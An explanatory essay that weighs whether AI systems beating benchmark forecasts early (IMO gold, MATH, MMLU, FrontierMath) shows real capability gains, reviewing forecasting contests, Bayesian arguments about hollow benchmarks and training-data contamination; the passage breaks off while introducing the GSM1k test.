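# Whether beating benchmarks early shows that forecasters underestimated real AI capability

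## The argument from missed forecasts and the objection to it

In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

AI systems have often reached test scores earlier than forecasters expected, sometimes by years. Many observers conclude that forecasters underestimate what AI can do. Others accept the scores but argue that they overstate ability. If so, a forecaster could predict too low a score and still be right about what the system can do.

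### Scores, capabilities and effects

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The Olympiad, an annual contest for high-school students, serves as a benchmark when a developer runs a system on its problems and graders mark the answers as they would a student's. A score forecast is a prediction of the best result any AI system will reach on a benchmark by a given date.

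To resolve a forecast question is to settle it by its stated rule once the outcome is known. Small differences in the rule can reverse the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute counts Olympiad gold as achieved in July 2025, but the prediction-market question *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* resolved to No on 29 July 2025 because it required a model that people outside the lab could run on the problems.

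Superforecasters earn the title mostly on geopolitical and economic questions, so their record is weak evidence of how well they know machine learning. The Olympiad forecast comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and experts in particular fields, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The experts' Olympiad forecast was somewhat better, at 8.6%.

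A capability is what a system can do across the range of tasks that a benchmark stands for, including tasks not in it. A score is one measurement. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public record behind AI forecasts, writes the relation as an equation. Without its indices it reads:

$$Y = h(\theta;\ p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

Y is the score, and θ is the system's underlying ability, which may have several dimensions. The function h represents a particular version of the benchmark. The score also depends on p, the way testers prompt the system or build an agent around it; r, the computing resources they let it use; and j, the grader. The last term is error. Costa does not fit the equation to data, but uses it to list everything that can change a score without a change in ability.

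In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, for example, Huang and Yang note that language models often struggle with Olympiad-level problems. But the leading models of 2025 reached gold level when Huang and Yang used them in a procedure that checks and refines draft solutions. In Costa's terms, the procedure changed p but not θ.

Scores can also hide differences in ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on one scale, points out that GPT and GPT-2, two early language models from OpenAI, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. A score that stays at zero through several generations of models and then climbs can make fairly steady progress look sudden.

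A real-world effect is a result of using AI, such as time saved, revenue, jobs or output. It depends on capability and on much else, including prices and how quickly firms reorganise their work. A forecaster can therefore misjudge capability and still be right about its effects. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concedes having underestimated how fast scores would rise, but correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

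### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the argument from missed forecasts goes like this:

1. Forecasters gave a low probability to an AI system reaching a certain score by a certain date.
2. An AI system reached the score by that date.
3. So the forecasters underestimated scores.
4. The score indicates a capability.
5. So the forecasters underestimated the capability.

Steps 1 and 2 are matters of record. Step 3 needs care, because an outcome with a 2.3% chance still happens about once in 43 tries. One miss is therefore weak evidence, but the 2022 tournament's AI questions produced a run of misses in the same direction, which is stronger evidence.

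*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, makes a typical version of the argument. It opens a passage on unpredictability with the claim that AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade". Much of the support comes from benchmark scores. Scores on two older benchmarks exceeded forecasts, and the best FrontierMath result rose from 2% to 25% within months of that benchmark's release in November 2024. Because this evidence is about scores and the conclusion is about capabilities, the argument depends on step 4.

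Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems handle long tasks, handles that step more carefully. METR reports an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured by how long a skilled human needs. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the 50% time horizon for software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) abandoned the forecast ten months before it was due.

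The number was poor evidence, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not take it literally. Cotra's post, first published on the blog Planned Obsolescence, relies instead on the individual tasks. The model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months and were not among METR's tests. A defense of step 4 should use this kind of evidence, citing things the system did that the score does not already include.

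### The strong and the modest objection

Anyone who calls a benchmark hollow accepts that a system reached the score and that forecasters did not expect it to. The objection is therefore only to the fourth step, the claim that the score indicates a capability. It has a weaker and a stronger version, which people often treat as one.

In the strong form of the objection, the score is spurious. The usual explanation is contamination, which means that the model's training data included test questions, answers or close copies of them. A system can also learn shortcuts that work only on one test. In the modest form, the score is real and the system can do tasks like those in the benchmark, including new ones, but such tasks are a narrow part of the ability people have in mind when they read the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores 90%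 on a programming benchmark but may still be unable to build a working application.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts both forms of the objection in one sentence, suggesting that high scores may come from contamination, benchmark-specific tricks or focused optimisation. The distinction matters because the two forms lead to different predictions. If a score is spurious, the system should do worse on fresh questions of the same kind. If the score is real but narrow, the system should do well on those questions but poorly on other kinds of task, such as longer jobs with unclear instructions and no quick way to check the result.

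A high test score is more likely to reflect a narrow skill in a model than in a person. A person's high score on a reasoning test is fairly good evidence of broader ability, because most people have not spent years practising for the test and human abilities tend to rise and fall together. But developers can train a model towards a popular benchmark, and nobody has established that language models' abilities rise and fall together as people's do.

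In 2025 Dean Valentine, who might have been expected to welcome AI progress, published a widely read post on LessWrong titled "Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit". Romero (2025), in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit*, summarises its argument as a huge gap between models' benchmark gains and their real-world competence. Such a gap doesn't show which form of the objection is right, because it could arise either from models having seen the answers or from their having learned something true but too specialised.

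The strong form of the objection has little support in the case of the Olympiad. The contest sets new problems every year, so, as Huang and Yang point out, models released before the 2025 contest cannot have trained on its problems. Mathematicians' doubts were about protocol and scope. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* cites the contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, who said that the organisers could not validate the developers' methods, including how much computing they had used and whether people had helped. Terence Tao, a mathematician and former gold medallist, noted that what AI can do depends on how one tests it. The article adds that a research problem can take nine years, while the contest takes nine hours.

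That last point was fair in July 2025, but later results have weakened it. Todd admits expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing genuinely new insights, and had put the chance that AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class by December 2027 at 7%. Todd now writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. These results came from later, stronger systems, so they don't show that the medal-level systems of 2025 could do research. But a reader who took the medal as a sign that research mathematics was coming would have forecast better than one who dismissed it.

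The modest objection holds up better outside mathematics. Thane Ruthenis proposed a mechanism for it in the LessWrong discussion *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI*, arguing that language models work from a growing stock of template problems. Faced with a new problem, a model finds the closest template and fills in the details, whereas a person can build a fresh picture of the problem and correct it until it fits. On this account, a bigger stock of templates keeps raising scores but leaves models about as weak as before at innovation, reliability, problems that match no template, and making good use of extra time.

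Another participant answered that the same observations would fit an ability that was improving steadily but was still too low for anyone to notice. Suppose GPT-2 was four standard deviations worse than the average person at innovating, GPT-3 was three worse, GPT-4 was two worse, and o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model) was one worse. No one would yet have seen an AI innovate, even though each model was better at it than the last.

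The central question is whether the missing abilities were growing unseen or not growing at all, and evidence from the models available then could not settle it. Ruthenis accepted this and named o3 and GPT-5 or GPT-6, which were still to come, as systems that might prove the account wrong. By September 2025, o3 and GPT-5 were out. In a comment on *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (Zvi, 2025), Ruthenis called rapid progress "indisputable" but was surer than ever that language models would not scale to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can.

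### What the low forecast already implied

The probabilities constrain whether a sceptic can keep both the low score forecast and the low opinion of AI.

Take a forecaster who gives 5% to some capability existing by a certain date. If the capability exists, the forecaster thinks, a system will reach the benchmark score with probability 90%. Overall the forecaster gives the score 10%. These numbers fix another one that the forecaster may never have thought about, the chance of seeing the score without the capability. Of the 10%, the part that comes with the capability is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. The remaining 0.055 must come from cases without it, which have a total probability of 0.95:

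$$P(\text{score} \mid \text{no capability}) = \frac{0.055}{0.95} \approx 0.058$$

So the forecaster held, knowingly or not, that the score had only about a 6% chance without the capability. That makes the benchmark a good detector, roughly fifteen times likelier to show the score when the capability is there than when it is absent. Now a system reaches the score. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{capability} \mid \text{score}) = \frac{0.045}{0.10} = 0.45$$

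and belief in the capability should rise from 5% to 45%.

Suppose the forecaster objects that the benchmark never measured much, and raises the probability of the capability only to 10%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the score must then have been 0.045 / 0.10, or 45%, and its probability without the capability must have been 0.405 / 0.95, or about 43%. A forecaster who believed that in 2022 should have given the score about a 45% chance. If the forecaster leaves the probability of the capability unchanged, the forecast for the score should have been 90%.

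| Chance of the score without the capability | Score forecast this requires | Belief in the capability after the score |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 10% | 45% |
| 43% | 45% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% | 5% |

Calling a test hollow afterwards does not make the score forecast correct. It means the forecaster was wrong about the test rather than about AI, having thought the test hard to pass without the real ability. If someone finds the test answers in the training data, 45% is too high, but the forecaster still gave too little weight beforehand to that way of getting the score.

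The example also limits what the argument can show, because at 45% the forecaster still thinks the capability is slightly more likely to be absent than present. A missed score forecast can justify a ninefold rise in belief without establishing that the capability exists. People usually state step 5 of the argument more strongly than this evidence supports.

Forecasters are fully vindicated only if they expected high scores but low capability, and capability does turn out to be low. Ruthenis comes close. In *A Bear Case*, from March 2025, Ruthenis mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath by the end of that year, because the benchmark was not that difficult, and did not expect this to lead to a breakthrough. By Todd's figures, the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. If anything, Ruthenis expected high scores too soon, and can call the benchmark weak without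 contradicting an earlier forecast. But Ruthenis also doubted that longer chains of reasoning would solve mathematics, and wrote that solved mathematics might invalidate the other predictions. Mathematics is not solved, but the open problems that AI solved in 2026 count against Ruthenis's position, because they are in the field Ruthenis had chosen as the test.

### Evidence that would count

The best evidence for the argument comes from tasks that developers could not have prepared a system for. New questions of the same type are enough to answer the strong objection. Answering the modest objection requires tasks closer to the ability itself, and open research problems come very close. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes a set of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, chosen so that a program can check any proposed solution. These problems have no known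 answers that could leak, and solving one is real mathematics rather than a stand-in for it.

Such problems are still verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose results someone can check quickly and mechanically, and success on them may not carry over to work that is harder to check. Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar distinction in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Large software jobs that AI had completed by April 2026 helped move Greenblatt's estimate for full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. In the same post, Greenblatt expects AI to manage years' worth of human work on software tasks that are easy to check, and the gap between the two forecasts reflects how much Greenblatt thinks easy checking matters.

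Agreement between several benchmarks would also help, since a quirk of one test is unlikely to recur in all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides a little evidence of this kind, because extrapolating its combined scale in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later results. But every input to that scale is a benchmark, so a weakness common to benchmarks would affect the scale too. Costa also warns against counting results as if they were independent. In the audit, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from a single METR programme, with shared tasks and methods.

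A sharp fall in scores on new or reworded questions would support the strong objection. The modest objection would gain support if systems improved on benchmarks year after year while their results on ordinary work stayed flat. Slow growth in GDP or employment effects is much weaker evidence, because it would also occur if systems were capable but few firms had learned to use them.

Either kind of evidence is more informative when people say beforehand how they will interpret it. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* did this shortly before the 2025 contest, separating results that might merely generate hype from results that would show something new. Such a statement commits its author to an estimate of how likely the score would be without the capability, which the forecaster in the example did not state. Few such commitments exist for messy work, and 80,000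 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy tasks among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

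## How forecasts of benchmark scores turned out

Since 2021, several groups have collected numerical forecasts of benchmark scores and published comparisons with the actual results. Most of the forecasts were too low, some by a huge margin and some by almost nothing, and a few were too high.

### The miss on MATH and the year after it

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started one of the first of these contests in August 2021. His group used Hypermind, a platform for professional forecasters, to ask for predictions of the best score on four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH, which the group had built, is a set of competition problems with free-form answers. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what happens in a video. An adversarial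 version of CIFAR-10 measures robustness, meaning how well an image classifier performs on pictures altered to fool it. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000 over the four years. Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters earn most on average by stating the probabilities they believe.

For June 2022, the forecasters' central predictions were 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the best systems scored 50.3% and about 68%. The forecasters had considered scores that high very unlikely. The best score on video recognition was somewhat above the forecast of 73.0%, and the best score on robustness was somewhat below the forecast of 70.4%, but the forecasters had given both of those outcomes a reasonable chance.

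The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected a little over 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high at the time. Google's Minerva model reached that level three years early, raising the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the 2022 question resolved. If Google had published a day later, the question would have resolved at around 7%, and the 2022 forecast of 12.7% would have seemed too optimistic. The forecasts for the next few years would have been just as wrong, but this would not have been visible from the contest's first result.

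Part of the overconfidence may have come from Hypermind's form, which limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, a participant with a strong forecasting record, thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside Lifland's 90% interval without the limit. The limit hardly mattered for MATH, since Lifland was 90% sure that the result would have been above the 95th percentile of even a wider forecast. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety used a tool without the limit, and still gave only about a one-in-four chance that the record in 2026 would be higher than 50.3%, the score reached four years earlier.

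Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. When the group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But casual remarks like that are a poor guide to the numbers people give when asked for a forecast, as became clear the following year.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published personal forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, meaning that Steinhardt had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile. Both are ordinary outcomes for a well-calibrated forecaster. The crowd on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did better on MATH than they had the year before but missed MMLU badly again. At one point their median forecast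 for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two already published methods would have scored 74.2%.

Steinhardt forecast MATH scores partly from trends and partly from a list of likely improvements, guessing how much each would add. Most of the listed improvements happened, but the list left out an important one, that larger models usually also train on more data. Steinhardt also did not account for the new record-holder having much less specialised mathematical training than Minerva. These two errors had opposite effects on the forecast, so its accuracy was partly luck.

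The contest rules also lowered the 2023 MATH score, so forecasters had to predict which results would count as well as what AI could do. The paper that set the record described a further method that added about ten points, but that method used training data the contest did not allow. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% with a tool for running code, but the rules treated the tool as a calculator and excluded it.

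### The Persuasion Tournament's four AI results

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had more time and more reason to argue. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they discussed their forecasts in four stages over four months, with rewards both for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports that participants had given these probabilities to the actual results on four AI benchmarks. QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages of text.

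| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How damning these numbers are depends on how closely the four results were connected. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' to about 1 in 500:

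$$0.093 \times 0.072 \times 0.201 \times 0.023 \approx 0.00003$$

$$0.214 \times 0.25 \times 0.435 \times 0.086 \approx 0.002$$

But the same advances in language models lay behind all four results. At the opposite extreme, if AI would win Olympiad gold only when it also did well on the other three tests, the chance of all four results would equal the chance of the Olympiad result alone. The right figure is probably much closer to this extreme. Even so, the superforecasters' predictions implied at most about a 1 in 43 chance of the combination.

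Some of the gap between the groups came from how closely they followed the news. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, barely above what Minerva had just scored, though they raised it later. The experts' early forecasts were much higher, and Steinhardt suggested that they may simply have heard about Minerva before they made them.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology does not explain why they underestimated AI benchmark scores. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups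 were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm.

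The algorithms did well across all 38 questions partly because many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Their success is therefore weak evidence that forecasters should have extrapolated benchmark scores. A no-change forecast would have been badly wrong on MATH. Later surveys give better evidence about extrapolating AI scores.

### A crowd that came close

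The AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI progress, asked its readers to forecast AI scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. The 421 respondents came mostly through the newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI's analysis, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They probably expected more from near-term AI than almost any other group would have.

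| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in real Python software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
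| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

A RE-Bench score of 0 represents the starting code that testers give the AI system, and 1 represents the level human experts reached, so the scores are not percentages. The "after o3" figures are the ones OpenAI announced for its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was open.

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. About a third of respondents also gave 80% intervals, which should contain the actual score 80% of the time. Of all the intervals given for the five benchmarks, about 81% did, with rates ranging from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. The respondents were interested amateurs and junior professionals, and they showed no systematic overconfidence in forecasting a year of rapid progress.

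The one large miss was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI's analysis suggests two reasons, based on the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts. Some judged that the tasks looked hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would invite scrutiny, so they were forecasting corporate behaviour more than AI capability.

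The crowd's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. The crowd had sensible reasons for it, since developers were working hard on that benchmark and scores tend to climb quickly through the middle of the range. Epoch AI could not fully explain why scores stopped near 81%. Flawed questions probably account for only 5% to 10% of the test, and 87% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the models that Epoch AI ran, with different models failing on different tasks.

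The near-perfect median forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks because it combines forecasts that erred in opposite directions. The median was about 30% below the eventual result among forecasts made before o3 and about 10% above it among those made afterwards. The earlier forecasters had seen too little progress, while the later ones slightly overreacted to o3's jump in score. That jump was also partly an effect of measurement. OpenAI's own tests gave o3 about 25%, but Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, measured at most 18.7%, and the forecasts were scored against Epoch AI's tests. The analyst had expected the score to pass 50% easily in 2025 and thought 75% a reasonable guess, partly because o3 had made such a difference.

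Other results in the table also have caveats. The RE-Bench figure comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and stronger, untested models might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores are for somewhat different tests.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, reviewed the results on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. She pointed out that people are usually said to make the opposite errors, underestimating scores and overestimating usefulness.

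### The expert panel and FrontierMath

The AI Digest's respondents chose to take part because they were already interested in AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute chose the members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, launched in June 2025, more deliberately. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts (computer scientists, people working in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys and spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three. When forecasting scores, they give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles.

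In the first survey, the organisers asked participants to forecast the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The best score they showed participants was 19%, from April 2025. Superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts.

| End of | Median expert | Experts' 75th percentile (median) | Median member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 41.3% | 27% |
| 2027 | 55% | 70% | 38% |
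| 2030 | 75% | 93% | 50% |

The score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, ten points above the median expert's forecast but just inside the typical 75th percentile. That miss is unremarkable on its own, but the longer forecasts did far worse. According to Todd, the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. The typical expert had given a score that high less than a one-in-four chance even at the end of 2030. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, had forecast 97% for 2030, far more than most participants expected, and AI had almost reached that score with four years to go.

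In their written reasons, experts with high forecasts pointed to the speed of recent gains, to reasoning models being new and still improving, and to the ease of checking mathematical answers, which makes it easy to reward correct ones in training. One wrote that gains would speed up as scores approached 50%, because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Experts with low forecasts accepted the same curve but thought its steep part was over. Some doubted that the basic design of language models could handle advanced mathematics at all. In 2026 the experts with high forecasts turned out to be right about FrontierMath, though most of them had also expected scores to take longer to rise.

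Forecasts for hard programming problems were also too low, and models passed them sooner. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 14% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. Todd, who had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, gives a higher figure of 53% by the end of 2025.

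A reader of the institute's post noted that these percentages come from a set of only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and 14% means about two. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 points. The reader added that the previous top four models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two more than those models had together. The forecast was still wrong, because the question was about the best single model. But the rise from 7% to 33% makes the growth in what AI systems could collectively solve look bigger than it was.

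The panel also made forecasts about mathematical research, which are less open to the objection that benchmarks don't measure real ability. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. Todd cites an earlier survey of more than a thousand published AI researchers, in which the median forecast for AI solving such a problem was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation may take years. If the result holds up, experts who gave low forecasts for the benchmark cannot claim they were right about the underlying ability, at least in mathematics, because their profession's forecasts of that ability were also too low.

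### A forecast that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI companies automate programming and then reach superintelligence within a single year. It contains many specific predictions, many of them numerical. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own predictions for 2025 and measured progress as a multiple of the scenario's pace, so that 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Their overall figure was about 0.65, which they revised to about 0.75 in July 2026 with more data.

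At 65% of the scenario's pace, a year of its events takes about eighteen months, and at 75% it takes sixteen. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories of prediction, which put the pace between 58% and 66%, whereas counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The categories extend well beyond benchmarks and include computing power, company valuations and how much AI speeds up research. Progress on the research speedup fell behind largely because Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of what it had been in early 2025. They also graded their own predictions, though they put the individual predictions and outcomes in a public spreadsheet.

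The scenario's clearest benchmark overestimate was on SWE-bench Verified, where the AI Digest's respondents had also predicted too high a score. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It rose to 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted.

*AI 2027* described the course of events its authors thought most likely, but they expected progress to take longer on average, because events can be delayed by much more than they can come early. Todd makes this point and still counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period. The comparison with the expert panel supports that judgement, at least on mathematics. In the summer of 2025, the panel's median expert thought a FrontierMath score of 75% was more than five years away, and it took little more than one. *AI 2027* was a third too fast, a much smaller error than the panel's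 forecast, which was five times too slow, although this compares an average for *AI 2027* with the panel's worst case.

### How much extrapolation would have helped

Across the twelve benchmarks in these contests, the crowds' central forecasts were too low on ten and too high on two, adversarial CIFAR-10 and SWE-bench Verified. The AI Digest survey's forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were only slightly too low.

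People who extended recent trends generally did better than people who judged how hard a test looked. FrontierMath is a good place to see how much better. In August 2025, after the panel's experts had given their forecasts, Gemini 2.5 raised the best score from April's 19% to 29%. Because scores tend to follow an S-curve, the natural way to extend the trend is in log-odds, the logarithm of the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved:

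$$\ln\frac{0.19}{0.81} \approx -1.45, \qquad \ln\frac{0.29}{0.71} \approx -0.90$$

That is a rise of about 0.14 a month. Continuing at the same rate gives about 43% at the end of 2025, very near the actual 40.7%. It gives about 71% for September 2026, when the actual score was 94%, so progress in 2026 was faster than the trend. Even so, this line through two noisy points was closer than the median expert, who expected only 55% at the end of 2027.

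Forecasters also disagreed about where to start their trends. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate. Todd often chose a number halfway between the two, which turned out too low. Todd also admits to having thought about scores in the wrong units. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. The Epoch AI writer who expected FrontierMath to pass 50% in 2025 was too high, having given too much weight to one sudden jump.

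A low starting score also leaves more room for forecasts to be too low than too high. Researchers build benchmarks that current systems mostly fail, since a test that every system passes is no use for comparing them. Because a record score cannot fall, when the MATH record was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 5.8 points too high, but it could be 87 points too low. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would therefore make their largest errors, in points, by forecasting too low.

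Sudden leaps in scores excuse the size of some misses, but not the low probabilities forecasters gave to the actual results. A calibrated forecaster who knows that scores sometimes leap will give the forecast a long upper tail, so that results land in the top tenth of the distribution only about one time in ten. In Steinhardt's first contest and in the Persuasion Tournament, they landed there far more often than that. Forecasters could have known that such leaps were possible, because scores on LAMBADA, an older test of predicting missing words, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

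The twelve benchmarks also provide less evidence than twelve independent ones would. Much of the poor forecasting in both Steinhardt's contest and the Persuasion Tournament was on MATH and MMLU, FrontierMath appeared in two later surveys, and a single strong model can raise the record on several tests at once. Seven of the twelve test mathematics or some kind of programming, where developers have put in a great deal of effort and answers are easy to check. The surveys' organisers mostly chose benchmarks that people in the field were already watching, so we can't tell from this record whether forecasters do better on less prominent tests or whether progress on those is slower. AI did worse than expected on the robustness benchmark, which is weak evidence that progress may be slower on less prominent tests.

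The number of resolved forecasts is unlikely to grow quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists resolved forecasts among the field's gaps, and notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that scores get too high to separate the best systems. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 94% in less than two years. Once a benchmark saturates, forecasting organisers have to switch to a new one, which makes it hard to tell whether forecasters have improved or the new benchmark is just easier to predict.

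Accuracy in forecasting benchmark scores has so far been little guide to who is right on larger questions. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores, but those who expected them later were slightly more accurate, by a margin that could easily be chance. In the Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was unrelated to how dangerous people thought AI and other threats would be by 2100. One reason, according to Epoch AI's analysis, is that Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away, can expect similar benchmark scores and still disagree about how much those scores mean.

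## Whether contaminated training data explains the early scores

Many of the questions that AI answered earlier than expected were already on the public internet, so a model's training data could have included the questions or their answers. If leaked answers produced the record scores, the forecasters who predicted lower scores could still have been right about what AI could do.

### How a score rises without ability

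Developers train language models on huge collections of text, and a model that has read the answers to a test may learn to reproduce them. Suppose a model could solve a share *a* of the questions unaided, and has memorised the answers to a share *c* of them. If the memorised questions are no easier or harder than the rest, its score is

$$S = a + c\,(1 - a)$$

A model that could solve half the questions and has memorised a tenth of the answers scores 55%. On a new test of the same kind it would score 50%.

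Exact copies of questions are the easiest kind of contamination to remove. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) write in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that developers commonly delete training text that shares too many word sequences with a benchmark. But simple rephrasing can get a question past such a filter, as Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *LiveCodeBench*, and the model still learns the answer.

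Solutions can also leak without the questions. Some programming benchmarks consist of old bugs from public software projects, and every later version contains the fix. Training on that code teaches a model a lot about programming, but it also exposes the model to the test's answers.

A developer can also inflate a score without any leaked text, by tuning repeatedly against a public test. Suppose a developer has 20 equally capable versions of a model, each of which would average 50% on a test of 500 questions. If their results vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 54% by luck, and the developer will be tempted to release that version. New questions expose this inflation in the same way they expose contamination, though strictly speaking it is a different problem.

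### A twin for an old test

The most direct check for contamination is to write a new test that matches the old one and see whether scores fall. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They paid people to write new problems without help from language models, and kept 1,205 of them as a private test called GSM1k.

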